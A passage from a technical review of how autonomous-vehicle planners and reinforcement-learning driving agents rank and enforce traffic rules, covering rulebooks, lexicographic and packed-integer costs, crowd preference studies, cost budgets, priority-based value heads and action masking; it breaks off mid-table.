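In the main example, an obstacle partly blocks the ego vehicle's lane and there are four possible trajectories. Trajectory $a$ ends behind the obstacle. Trajectory $b$ squeezes past without leaving the lane. Trajectories $c$ and $d$ cross the lane boundary and keep their distance, with $d$ taking the longer way round. For simplicity, three of the four rules are yes-or-no:

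| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage: do not get stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping: do not cross the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance: stay far enough from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between and are not ranked against each other.

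Trajectory $b$ is longer than $a$ but does better on blockage, which is more important than length, so $b$ is strictly better. Trajectories $c$ and $d$ also beat $a$ on blockage, which outranks lane keeping too. They differ from each other only in length, and $c$ is better because it is shorter.

That settles four of the six pairs. Trajectory $b$ does worse than $c$ on clearance but better on lane keeping. The only rule above either of these is blockage, and $b$ and $c$ tie on it, so neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. The same is true of $b$ and $d$. A planner with this rulebook can rule out $a$ and $d$, but it has no basis for choosing between $b$ and $c$.

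Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as a feature, because they leave manufacturers free to choose. A moving car has to do something, however, so the developer eventually closes the gap:

| Added priority | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | $b, c, d, a$ |
| Clearance above lane keeping | $c, d, b, a$ |

They tested both versions in a planner for a Renault Zoe, replacing the yes-or-no clearance score with a graded one. When lane keeping had priority, the planned path stayed inside the lane but came too close to the stationary vehicle. When clearance had priority, the path crossed the lane boundary.

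The rank of blockage matters just as much. If the obstacle is so wide that $b$ is impossible, trajectory $c$ still beats $a$, so the car crosses the line whichever of the two middle rules comes first. That would be illegal behind the van on the German road with the solid line.

### Three ways to refine a rulebook

A developer who extends a rulebook needs to know that earlier decisions will survive. Censi and colleagues permit three operations.

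Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no ranking between them, as in the table above. It can't reverse an existing ranking or separate two rules of equal rank.

Rule aggregation merges two rules of equal rank into one. The merged score must rise whenever one of the original scores rises and the other stays the same. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, but the larger of the two scores doesn't, because it can stay the same when the smaller one rises. In an experiment that merged a rule against changing lanes close to a junction with a rule against sharp turning, the planner's path depended on the weight given to turning. Aggregation therefore brings back the weights that ranking was meant to avoid, but only among rules of the same rank.

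Rule augmentation adds a new rule, which must go below all the existing ones.

The theorem guarantees that if one trajectory was strictly better than another before any of these operations, it is still strictly better afterwards. It doesn't preserve ties, because a new lowest-priority rule may separate two trajectories that were equally good. It also doesn't guarantee that any new ranking is sensible.

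The restriction on new rules is necessary because adding a rule could otherwise undo a decision that somebody may already have tested and approved. For example, a developer might add a rule about distance from pedestrians on the opposite pavement when $c$ passes closer to one than $d$ does. If the developer places the rule just above path length, the order of $c$ and $d$ reverses. If the rule is left unranked against path length, their order becomes undecided.

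This limits one of the uses that Censi and colleagues suggest, an international base rulebook to which each country adds its own rules. A national rule about solid lines should not rank below path length or passenger comfort. To keep the guarantee, the base rulebook would have to contain only the highest-priority rules, with national law added below them and comfort and path length added last. A developer who starts with a complete rulebook and inserts national law in the middle has to test the old decisions again.

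### One centimetre against everything else

Once all rules stand in a single list, a different problem appears. Suppose clearance ranks above staying on the correct side of the road, and traffic leaves no way to keep the full clearance:

| | Trajectory P | Trajectory Q |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clearance (m) | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Time on the wrong side (s) | 0 | 6 |

Lexicographic order selects Q because of the single centimetre, and would do so even if the six seconds in the oncoming lane were sixty. A centimetre is probably less than the error in the vehicle's estimate of the obstacle's position, so sensor noise would often determine the choice.

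*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* raises the same objection with an example in which a trajectory with scores of 3.005 and 100 ranks above one with scores of 3.006 and 2.

The problem arises only when the planner can't obey the higher rule. All trajectories that obey it score exactly zero, so they tie and the lower rules decide among them. Strict order therefore often works well in ordinary traffic, but it goes wrong when rules conflict, which is the situation developers rank rules to handle.

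Continuous scores also make the order hard to compute. Most optimization programs minimize a single number, and no finite weight on the higher rule guarantees that a weighted sum of the scores preserves the order. With a weight of 1,000, for example, a difference of 0.001 in the higher rule counts only as much as a difference of 1 in the lower one. A larger weight moves the problem to smaller differences. More complicated formulas don't help in general, because there is usually no way to map continuous lexicographic scores to single numbers without changing the order.

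The standard alternative is to optimize one rule at a time. The program finds the lowest possible score on the first rule, keeps that score fixed while it minimizes the second, and continues down the list. With twelve rules, it solves twelve problems for each plan, with more constraints each time.

### Coarse levels packed into one number

The 2026 paper replaces each continuous score with a few levels of violation. Level 0 means that the trajectory keeps the rule. The developer sets the thresholds for the higher levels, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might both be level 1, while 10 km/h is several levels higher. Trajectories at the same level for one rule count as equal on that rule and are compared on the next rule in the order of priority.

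With a limited number of levels, one whole number can represent the complete order. Each rule gets its own group of binary digits, and the most important rule gets the leftmost group. If rule $i$ has levels 0 to $m_i$, its group needs

$$b_i=\lceil\log_2(m_i+1)\rceil$$

binary digits. The program shifts each level to the left by the combined width of all the groups below it and adds the results.

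The paper's example has three rules. Collision has levels 0 and 1 and needs one digit. Progress has levels 0 to 6 and needs three. Lane keeping has levels 0 to 3 and needs two. The total is therefore

$$s = 32\cdot\text{collision} + 4\cdot\text{progress} + \text{lane}.$$

A car approaches a broken-down vehicle and has five options. A high level on the progress rule means that the car gets less far than it should:

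| Behaviour | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Passes further out, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The worst possible total without a collision is $4\cdot 6+3=27$, which is below 32, so no combination of lower-priority violations can outweigh a collision. The same holds between progress and lane keeping. An ordinary optimization program can therefore minimize $s$ directly.

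The levels can reverse the strict order, which is sometimes desirable. The car in the third row gets slightly further than the one in the second, so strict order on the original scores would rank it higher. But both progress scores are between 5 and 7 and fall into the same level, so the cars are ranked by lane keeping, which puts the one in the second row ahead.

Levels do not completely remove the oversensitivity. If clearance has thresholds every 10 centimetres, two trajectories that differ by one centimetre will usually share a level, but about one time in ten a threshold falls between them, and the centimetre again outweighs all lower-priority rules. Because level 0 contains only perfect compliance, a trajectory that breaches a rule by one millimetre also ranks below one that complies, however badly the compliant one violates lower-priority rules. This is right for collisions, but for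 clearance it is better to build a tolerance into the rule itself.

The number of levels involves a trade-off. One of the paper's experiments used a very simple simulated system with eight conflicting rules, for which the exact lexicographic optimum is known. With five levels per rule, the example solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it keep the third rule when the exact solution could not. Over 10,000 random versions, this kind of error shrank as the number of levels grew. In the example, giving more levels to the higher rules worked better with fewer than 40 levels in total, and an even distribution worked better with 40 or more.

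This experiment treats the strict order as correct and measures how far the levels depart from it. The paper, however, introduced levels partly because the strict order is too sensitive. The results show how to approximate the strict order with little computation, but not how many levels produce the best driving.

The main test applied twelve rules to 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for planners. The top two rules, on the vehicle's physical limits and on collisions, had one level of violation each, and the other ten had 31 each. The total therefore needs $2+10\cdot5=52$ bits, which fit into an ordinary 64-bit integer.

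| | One combined number | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios without a solution | – | 51.3% |
| Average time per plan | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |

Where the second method found a solution, the two methods did almost equally well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because the program enforced the fixed scores by discarding random samples that missed them, and a different optimizer might fail less often. The new method is not quite fast enough, since the planner is meant to make a new plan every 0.2 seconds and each plan took nearly 0.4 seconds on a workstation processor.

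### The error value in ScenicRules

The *ScenicRules* benchmark of Chang and colleagues also condenses a rulebook into one number, but with less information. Each rule gets the weight $2^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority. The error value of a trajectory is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. Their example has four rules with weights 8, 4, 1 and 1. A trajectory that breaks "no collision" at the top and "right clearance" at the bottom has an error value of $8+1=9$.

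For yes-or-no violations, ranking trajectories by this number never contradicts the rulebook. Suppose a rule has $m$ rules beneath it, so its weight is $2^m$. If those $m$ rules are listed so that each comes after all the rules it outranks, the $k$-th has at most $k-1$ rules beneath it and a weight of at most $2^{k-1}$. Their weights therefore add up to at most $2^m-1$, so breaking the higher rule always outweighs breaking everything beneath it. If the better trajectory breaks several rules that the worse one keeps, each of them lies beneath some rule that only the worse one breaks, so the worse trajectory still has the larger sum.

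When the rules form a single list without gaps, the error value equals the packed number with one level of violation per rule. It therefore ignores severity, as any yes-or-no check does. It can be used to count failures in a test, but as a training cost it would not reward an agent for making a violation less severe.

It also ranks cases that the rulebook left unranked, sometimes for bad reasons. In the obstacle example, blockage has three rules beneath it and weighs 8, while lane keeping and clearance have only path length beneath them and weigh 2 each. The sum omits path length because it is not a yes-or-no rule. Trajectory $a$ scores 10, and $b$, $c$ and $d$ each score 2. The rulebook did not rank $b$ against $c$, but it did rank $c$ against $d$, and the sum makes both pairs ties.

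Suppose we add a rule about signalling before a lane change, ranked below lane keeping and above path length, and all four trajectories obey it. Lane keeping now has two rules below it, so its weight doubles to 4, while the weight of clearance stays at 2. Trajectory $b$ now has an error value of 2 and $c$ has 4, so $b$ comes out better, although neither trajectory has changed and the rulebook still ranks neither above the other. When two rules are not ranked against each other, the error value gives more weight to the one with more rules below it. Anyone who reports error values for a rulebook with such gaps should also report which rules were broken.

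### Who decides the order

A rulebook determines what follows from a ranking of the rules, but the ranking has to come from outside it, whether from the engineers who build the vehicle, the law, or the people who share the road with it.

It is mostly engineers who now decide the order of the rules. In the twelve-rule list of *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, staying in the lane ranks above giving way at a junction. If all the higher rules tie, the planner would enter a junction in front of a vehicle with priority to avoid putting a wheel over a lane boundary. Few driving instructors would agree with that order. The list was probably good enough for testing an optimizer, but another project could easily adopt it on the assumption that the order had been carefully considered.

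The decision can also involve the manufacturer's own interests. Censi and colleagues simulated an unavoidable crash in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the ego vehicle's lane and one in the opposite lane. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake, which reduced the impact speed. When collisions for which the ego vehicle would be at fault ranked above those caused by others, the planner kept the vehicle in its lane, and it hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

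Under the second ranking, the ego vehicle therefore avoids blame but crashes harder. With full braking, it would hit the vehicle in its own lane at roughly 4 m/s, and one more metre of braking distance would reduce that to about 3.4 m/s. There are good arguments for staying in the lane, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, but a manufacturer that has to pay for at-fault crashes shouldn't decide the matter. Censi and colleagues, who worked for such a manufacturer, agree that engineers should not make these choices. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion, and would leave the rest to each manufacturer.

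Existing law provides only part of such an order, usually through exceptions. The British exception for passing a stationary vehicle, for example, in effect ranks getting past the vehicle above not crossing the line. But legislators mostly write statutes for drivers who can obey them, so statutes rarely specify which of two breaches is preferable when one is unavoidable. Fines roughly indicate which breaches legislators consider worse, but they also reflect how common an offence is and how easily the police can prove it.

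The number of rules also makes them hard to rank. nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups. Chang and colleagues count more than $10^{35}$ possible orders for only 19 rules. They therefore sort their rules into seven groups and rank the groups, which can be done in 5,040 ways. Their default ranking puts immediate safety first, then keeping to the road and the correct side, then clearance and similar rules, with progress and comfort last.

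This grouping also suggests a better answer to the obstacle example. The rule against driving on the wrong side of the road ranks above the clearance rule, but the rule against leaving one's lane ranks below it. The car would therefore choose $c$ if the next lane runs in the same direction and $b$ if it carries oncoming traffic. When two rules seem impossible to rank, one of them may combine two rules that have different priorities.

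One fixed order may still not suit every situation. Chang and colleagues would rank progress above road rules for an ambulance on duty, and would move clearance up the list for a car with weak brakes. Some control methods can't use an order that leaves pairs of rules uncompared. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) relax rules in order of priority until their controller finds a feasible manoeuvre, so any two rules must be either ranked or equal. They suggest settling uncompared pairs through empirical studies or by learning from local data.

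### What people prefer

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) created 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories. They showed pairs of these trajectories to multiple annotators, who chose the one they preferred. For one pair, eight annotators preferred the first trajectory and two preferred the second.

The comparisons for a scenario are not always consistent, so the analysis uses a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each trajectory $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

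$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The program chooses the strengths that best fit the votes. The stronger trajectory in each pair counts as the crowd's preference.

Helou and colleagues had written a rulebook by hand without using these data. They compared it with models that learn from the votes, and Chang and colleagues later published the agreement with the crowd:

| Model | Agreement with the crowd |
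|---|---|
| Rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting together) | 82.3% ± 2.4 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The differences between the models are about as large as the margins of error, so the rulebook does nearly as well as models trained on the votes. An engineer can also read the rulebook to see why it preferred one trajectory. The rulebook that Chang's group wrote for their benchmark scored about the same.

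The remaining fifth of the pairs is harder to interpret. Chang's group attribute much of the shortfall to disagreement between people, since the median annotator agreed with the crowd in about 84 percent of cases. This is partly right, but a model can exceed 84 percent because it only has to predict the majority. If seven people in ten always prefer the same trajectory, the model can be right every time. The votes do limit accuracy on close pairs. If the population were split 55 to 45, ten random voters would produce a majority for the wrong side about a quarter of the time, although pooling many comparisons in one model reduces this error.

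High agreement is also weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems. If one trajectory is better than another on every rule, any order of the rules gives the right answer. Only pairs in which the rules conflict can show whether clearance should come before lane keeping, so a study meant to set priorities should report its results for those pairs separately.

Chang and colleagues came closest to testing the order itself. They kept immediate safety at the top and let a program reorder the other four groups separately for each scenario, which raised agreement from 81 to 86 percent. They conclude that people's priorities depend on the situation. However, the program had 24 possible orders to choose from in each scenario, and it appears to have chosen using the same votes that were then used to measure agreement, so the gain may be partly an artefact.

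One of their cases is still convincing. In it, several pedestrians come close to the car, and the default rulebook favours a lane change to restore the clearance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. No single priority for the clearance rule suits both this case and one where the car itself drives too close to people. A better fix is to split the rule by who caused the breach, much as the at-fault rule splits collisions.

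Annotators can judge only what they see. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of videos showing simplified views of seven scenarios from above. The paper describes the survey as a benchmark, not a representative study of the population. People watching from above can't feel hard braking, and they may see a cyclist the driver could not have seen. They may also prefer illegal driving. Most of the motorway drivers in the recordings broke at least one rule, and annotators who drive the same way might well approve of an illegally short gap.

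Crowd judgments are therefore useful for finding rankings that nobody would accept and for settling minor questions, such as whether clearance or lane keeping matters more when either choice is legal. They are poorly suited to deciding whether a car may break the law or whose safety comes first, so a regulator should set those priorities. Until one does, developers should at least publish the order they use.

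## Training a driving policy on rule violations

A planner with a ranked list of rules compares complete trajectories and picks the best. A learning agent chooses one action at a time, so it needs to estimate what is likely to follow from each action. Most learning algorithms represent this estimate as a value, the expected total of future rewards, with later ones discounted. Developers can account for rule violations in the estimate by subtracting them from the reward, keeping them below a set limit, or estimating them separately for each rule and comparing the estimates in order of priority. They can also remove the violating actions before the agent chooses.

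### Subtracting violations from the reward

With $m$ rules and a weight $w_i$ for each, the agent learns from the reward

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,c_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The simplest method is to combine the costs into a weighted sum, which gives a single number that any learning algorithm can use. Only the weights have to be chosen, but they are hard to get right. The agent adds up costs over the whole drive, so a small cost at every step can outgrow a large one that occurs once. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known failure of this kind. An obstacle blocks the road, and the agent loses a little reward for every step without progress and a lot for a collision. A human driver would wait, but the agent may drive into the obstacle because the small losses from a long wait add up to more than the penalty for the collision.

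Whether this happens can depend on the discount factor, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Suppose each waiting step costs 0.1 and a collision costs 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless wait has a total discounted cost of only 10, so the agent waits. With 0.999, that total is 100, and at ten steps per second, colliding has the lower cost if the obstacle stays for more than about 70 seconds.

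Too little weight on progress causes the opposite failure, an agent that never moves. For this reason, Abouelazm and colleagues do not put progress at the bottom of their hierarchy, as rulebooks often do. Below the traffic rules, their weights fall by a factor of four per level:

| Level | What it covers | Reward, penalty or weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of the drive | Collision | −25 to −50, depending on speed |
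| | Leaving the road | −50 |
| | Arrival | +25 or +50, depending on lane position |
| Traffic rules | Speed limits, red lights | −1 per step |
| Progress and risk | Distance covered, closeness to other traffic | weight 1 |
| Driving style | Target speed, lane centre | weight 0.25 |
| Comfort | Acceleration, its rate of change, steering | weight 0.0625 |

The risk term grows when the agent comes closer to another vehicle than its worst-case stopping distance allows, which gives the agent an incentive to slow down well before a crash. The tests used junctions without signals in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the densest traffic, the agent with the full reward collided in 38.8 percent of drives, compared with 62.7 percent without the risk term. But it also left the road in 12.8 percent of drives, which never happened without the risk term. The agent probably leaves the road at times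 because the risk term pushes it away from other cars.

The penalty for breaking a traffic rule can rarely have applied in this experiment, because the junctions had no red lights and the agent's top speed was 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). The penalty is also weak, since one step of running a red light subtracts only as much reward as one step at full speed adds.

### A smaller penalty where an exception applies

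If the weight on lane keeping is fixed, an agent receives the same penalty for leaving its lane on an empty road as for doing so to pass a parked van. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) vary the weight with the situation in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. Their agent drives an 80-metre route in CARLA where an object blocks its lane beside a solid line. The reward includes three LTL rules, each an "always" formula: no collision, stay in the lane, stay on the road. As the agent approaches the obstacle, the program multiplies the penalties for leaving the lane and the road by 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 60 for finishing in its own lane and 10 for finishing elsewhere.

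The lane penalty is proportional to the distance driven. If its additional scaling factor is 1, the penalty for driving twenty metres in the other lane is 20 normally and 2 under the exception. Both are well below the reward of 60 for finishing, so with these numbers the best policy would pass the obstacle even without the exception. The lower penalty probably helps mainly early in training, when the agent has often received the lane penalty but has rarely reached the end. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, the master's thesis on which the work builds, Qin (2023) reports better learning curves and final performance with the rulebook than without it. Qin also notes that the method has limited effectiveness at higher speeds, and leaves automatic tuning of the coefficients to future work.

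Bogdoll and colleagues fixed the planned speed and duration of each manoeuvre, so the agent could choose only how far to move sideways and could not decide to wait. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn to steer round an obstacle and return to its lane, but not whether it can tell when crossing the solid line is justified. The description of the scenarios also doesn't mention oncoming traffic. Bogdoll and colleagues assume that German law lets drivers cross a solid line when their lane is blocked, although the clause that bans crossing lists no exceptions.

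The program uses the simulator's data to determine when to apply the exception. This works in training, but on the road the policy has to recognize such situations from its images. If a developer applied the exception to every stationary object ahead, including the last car in a queue at a red light, the agent could learn to overtake the queue on the wrong side.

### A budget with a multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a budget for the cost and let a program find the weight. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control* states the constrained learning problem from the first section in a form that makes this possible. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the budget. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) then gives the problem as

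$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -J_r(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

For any fixed value of the multiplier $\lambda$, the policy faces an ordinary weighted sum in which $\lambda$ is the weight of the cost. The derivative of the expression with respect to $\lambda$ is $J_c(\pi)-d$, so the program repeatedly moves the multiplier in that direction:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big).$$

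The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it, but never becomes negative. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each change.

A budget such as "at most one crossing per five vans" is easier to discuss with a lawyer than a weight of 5.3. The method requires a reliable estimate of the policy's current cost and a budget that some policy can meet. If no policy can meet it, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward for driving well hardly affects training.

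Even with an achievable budget, the result can be odd. Suppose all vans are identical, passing one earns 10 and waiting earns 5. Crossing the line costs 1, the budget is 0.2 crossings per van, and the learning rate is 2. The agent crosses whenever the multiplier is below 5. If it adapts fully between updates, training goes like this:

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
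| Multiplier | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Agent | crosses | crosses | crosses | crosses | waits | waits | waits | waits | crosses | waits |

From update 4 on, the agent crosses in one update out of five, which matches the budget. But any version the developer saves will cross behind every van or behind none. To use the whole budget, a single policy would have to cross at random with a probability of 20 percent. Smaller learning rates and slower policy changes reduce these swings. Real vans also differ, so the agent can cross only where it gains the most. Developers should still measure the cost of the saved policy, because it can differ greatly from the average over training.

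*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such a multiplier with LTL monitors. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The paper compares a strict cost limit of 0.02 with a relaxed one of 0.1, and warns that limits that are too relaxed can lead to reckless driving. In a separate navigation task, the agent's behaviour remained stable across a threefold range of limits.

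One of the comparison agents used the same kind of multiplier but had no memory of the LTL rules. It achieved the highest reward, 23.23, but had a violation cost of 56.98, which the results table left out. A multiplier can enforce a rule only if its cost includes violations of that rule, and the agent can comply reliably only if its state contains the history the rule depends on.

### Separate value estimates compared by priority

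Enough progress can outweigh a violation with both a weighted sum and a multiplier. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the objectives separate. Its network processes camera and lidar data in a shared part, then splits into five outputs, called heads, which estimate the value of each possible action for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. The agent first discards the actions that are clearly worse for safety, then compares the remaining ones on risk, and so on. Training follows the same order, so the progress head learns only from actions that were kept after the safety, risk and lane-keeping comparisons.

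An objective should determine the choice between two actions only when one is clearly better, because learned values are noisy and two actions almost never tie exactly. Under strict priority, the agent might give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and so never move. Lexicographic planners are also oversensitive in this way, but here errors in the estimates make the problem worse. The method therefore needs a tolerance for each objective. If two actions differ by less than the tolerance, they count as equal and the choice depends on the next objective.

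To compare actions, Abouelazm and colleagues estimate a distribution of returns for each one, represented by quantiles. The 10 percent quantile, for example, is the return that the agent falls below one time in ten. After scaling the estimates for an objective, the program takes the best value that any action offers at each quantile, and scores an action by its average distance from these best values:

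$$\text{score}(a)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|Z_k(a)-\max_{b} Z_k(b)\Big|$$

Here $Z_k(a)$ is the scaled return of action $a$ at quantile $k$. The formula compares only average returns, although the paper presents it as a comparison of whole distributions. Since no action can exceed the maximum, the distance is always the maximum minus $Z_k(a)$. When the program subtracts one action's score from another's, the maxima cancel, leaving the difference between the two average returns. If all actions share one scale, as the description suggests, an action with rare disasters counts the same as a steady one with the same average. The agent then couldn't distinguish frequent small violations of traffic rules from a rare large one.

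The agent drove through the same types of junction as the 2025 agent, again without signals. These are the results in the densest traffic:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward, 2025 agent | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |
| Weighted reward, 2026 baseline | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| Weighted reward, 2026 baseline with five heads | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
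| Priority, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Priority, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |

The best version of the priority method reached its goal in 20 percentage points more drives than the simple baseline. But the gain depends on the tolerance, and at 0.4 the method did worse than a weighted reward with the same number of heads. The developer therefore has to tune tolerances instead of choosing weights.

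The 2025 agent's collision rate was close to that of the best priority agent, though the comparison is rough because the two used different learning algorithms. The priority agent improved mainly by staying on the road. The reward has no terms for signs, signals or right of way, so "lane keeping" is its closest term to a traffic law.

### Blocking actions that break a rule

With all these methods, the agent breaks rules during training and may continue to afterwards. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, prevent this by action masking. Before each decision, a program identifies the actions that comply with the rules, and the agent can choose only from those.

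Their agent steers a ship under the international collision regulations (COLREGS). It first computes every position the other vessel could reach, given that vessel's maximum speed and acceleration. A diagram of modes then determines which rule applies. A ship that must give way, for instance when it meets another head-on or overtakes it, has to change course, while a ship with priority has to hold its course and speed. A search finds manoeuvres that satisfy the applicable formula. If a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over, because the rule on last-minute manoeuvres ranks above the others. The duty to hold course ranks lowest.

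In simulated critical encounters, this agent never collided or broke a formalized rule, during training or afterwards, and it usually reached its goal. Agents given the rules only through the reward often broke them and collided, even after training. These results strongly support blocking where its assumptions hold.

However, the method makes strong assumptions. There are exactly two vessels, both under power, on open water without obstacles, and the program knows the other vessel's state without error. Krasowski and Althoff limit the number to two because, with three, COLREGS can require conflicting actions, such as holding course for one vessel and turning away for another.

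Cars nearly always share the road with more than one other vehicle, and they drive much closer together. A car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² can move one lane over (3.5 metres) in about 1.3 seconds. If the program must allow for everything the neighbouring cars could physically do, it will often find no safe action on a busy motorway. The developer then has to assume that other drivers obey some rules too, and the guarantee holds only while they obey them.

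Blocking also makes a rule a ban again instead of a cost, so it suits rules that the ego vehicle can always obey and that have few exceptions, such as the maximum speed for its type. A developer can block violations of those rules and use costs for the rest.

### German motorway rules in a planner's cost

Few driving agents are trained with formulas from a road code. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* describes one of the exceptions. Its agent uses the safe-distance rule (R_G1), the shortened rule on passing on the right (R_I2), and a new rule (R_I6) that requires the ego vehicle to be in the rightmost lane where a no-overtaking sign applies.

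The work addresses a weakness of planners with a short horizon. Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking a long lorry as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Every trajectory complies for the next two seconds, so a planner with a two-second horizon continues to overtake. By the time the sign is within the horizon, the vehicle may no longer have room to return to the right lane.

Many learning algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which estimates the value of each state. Here a motion planner replaces the actor. Every half second, it generates trajectories two seconds long, removes those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and selects the one with the lowest cost. The cost includes the critic's values with the sign reversed, so a state likely to lead to a violation raises the trajectory's cost. An engineer can inspect the candidate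 trajectories and add other costs, which would be much harder with a neural network as the actor.

The experiment used 100 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings. The scenarios contain no signs that ban overtaking, so the researchers added one to each, at a random position between 100 and 350 metres along the road. They trained a critic for each rule in a separate phase of 20,000 steps. The reward was 10 times the rule's robustness plus 8 times a progress term. The paper ranks the rules, with safe distance first and passing on the right last, but the separate phases don't use this ranking. A planner that used all three critics would need to weight them against each other.

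The progress term was necessary because, without it, the values fell near the destination. If the car receives a reward of 1 at every step for complying with the rule, and the discount factor is 0.99 as in the paper, the value is about 87 with 200 steps left. It drops below 10 with 10 steps left, because fewer rewards remain. A planner that prefers states with high values would then avoid arriving. A violation score that is zero for compliance would not cause this fall, but it would give a car that never moves the same score as any other compliant car, so the agent would still need a reward for progress.

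The main result is a map of the critic's values around a sign at 300 metres. The values start to fall about 70 metres before the sign, while the baseline, which evaluates the rule directly, reacts from 50 metres. The paper explains that the baseline starts to react there because it detects signs only from 50 metres. The critic's input includes the distance to any sign within 100 metres, so a baseline with that range might have reacted earlier than the critic.

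The shape of the map is better evidence, because the values fall earlier in the left lane than in the right. This makes sense, since a car on the left needs more time to move over. A longer detection range alone would not produce this pattern.

In the paper's learning curves, the critic's predictions for the safe-distance rule eventually explained about 90 percent of the variance in the actual returns. However, the average reward for the same rule fell from about 300 to 150 over the first 50 training steps and then stayed there. A critic can therefore predict violations accurately while the car keeps committing them. For R_I2, the predictions remained unstable, probably because this rule depends on many other vehicles.

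The paper concludes that its method outperforms the planner without learning, but it doesn't count either planner's violations. The maps make it plausible that the critic gives useful early warnings, and counting violations on the same 100 scenarios would have tested this directly.

### The Highway Code and a vision-language-action model

A newer kind of driving agent, the vision-language-action model, takes a camera image and a text prompt and produces a driving action along with an explanation in words. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained such a model to imitate an automated driver in CARLA on about 20,000 images. They then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on three checks from the British Highway Code, written in first-order logic, a logic of objects and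 their properties:

- **Speed (Rules 124 and 125)**: stay below the lowest of several limits, which depend on the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Following distance (Rule 126)**: keep a base stopping distance, multiplied by a factor for the worst of the current conditions.
- **Priority (Rules H1 and H2)**: slow down for pedestrians at a turning or crossing, and for cyclists at some crossings.

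For each image, the driving model proposes four actions. A second model, which stays fixed during training, extracts predicates such as "wet road" from the image. A program predicts where each action would take the car over a short horizon, and a logic engine checks the result against the traffic rules. Training then makes the driving model more likely to choose the actions that scored better than the others.

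Each active rule, meaning one that applies to the scene, scores +1 if the action keeps it and −1 if the action breaks it. The reward is the average of these scores plus 0.05 times the share of active rules kept. If $f$ is that share, the reward simplifies to $2.05f-1$. With three active rules, an action earns 1.05 if it keeps all of them and about 0.37 if it breaks exactly one. Driving 1 mph over the speed limit lowers the reward as much as failing to slow down for a child, and exceeding the limit by more doesn't lower it further.

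The loss from a single violation also shrinks as more rules become active:

| Active rules | All kept | One broken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −1.00 | 2.05 |
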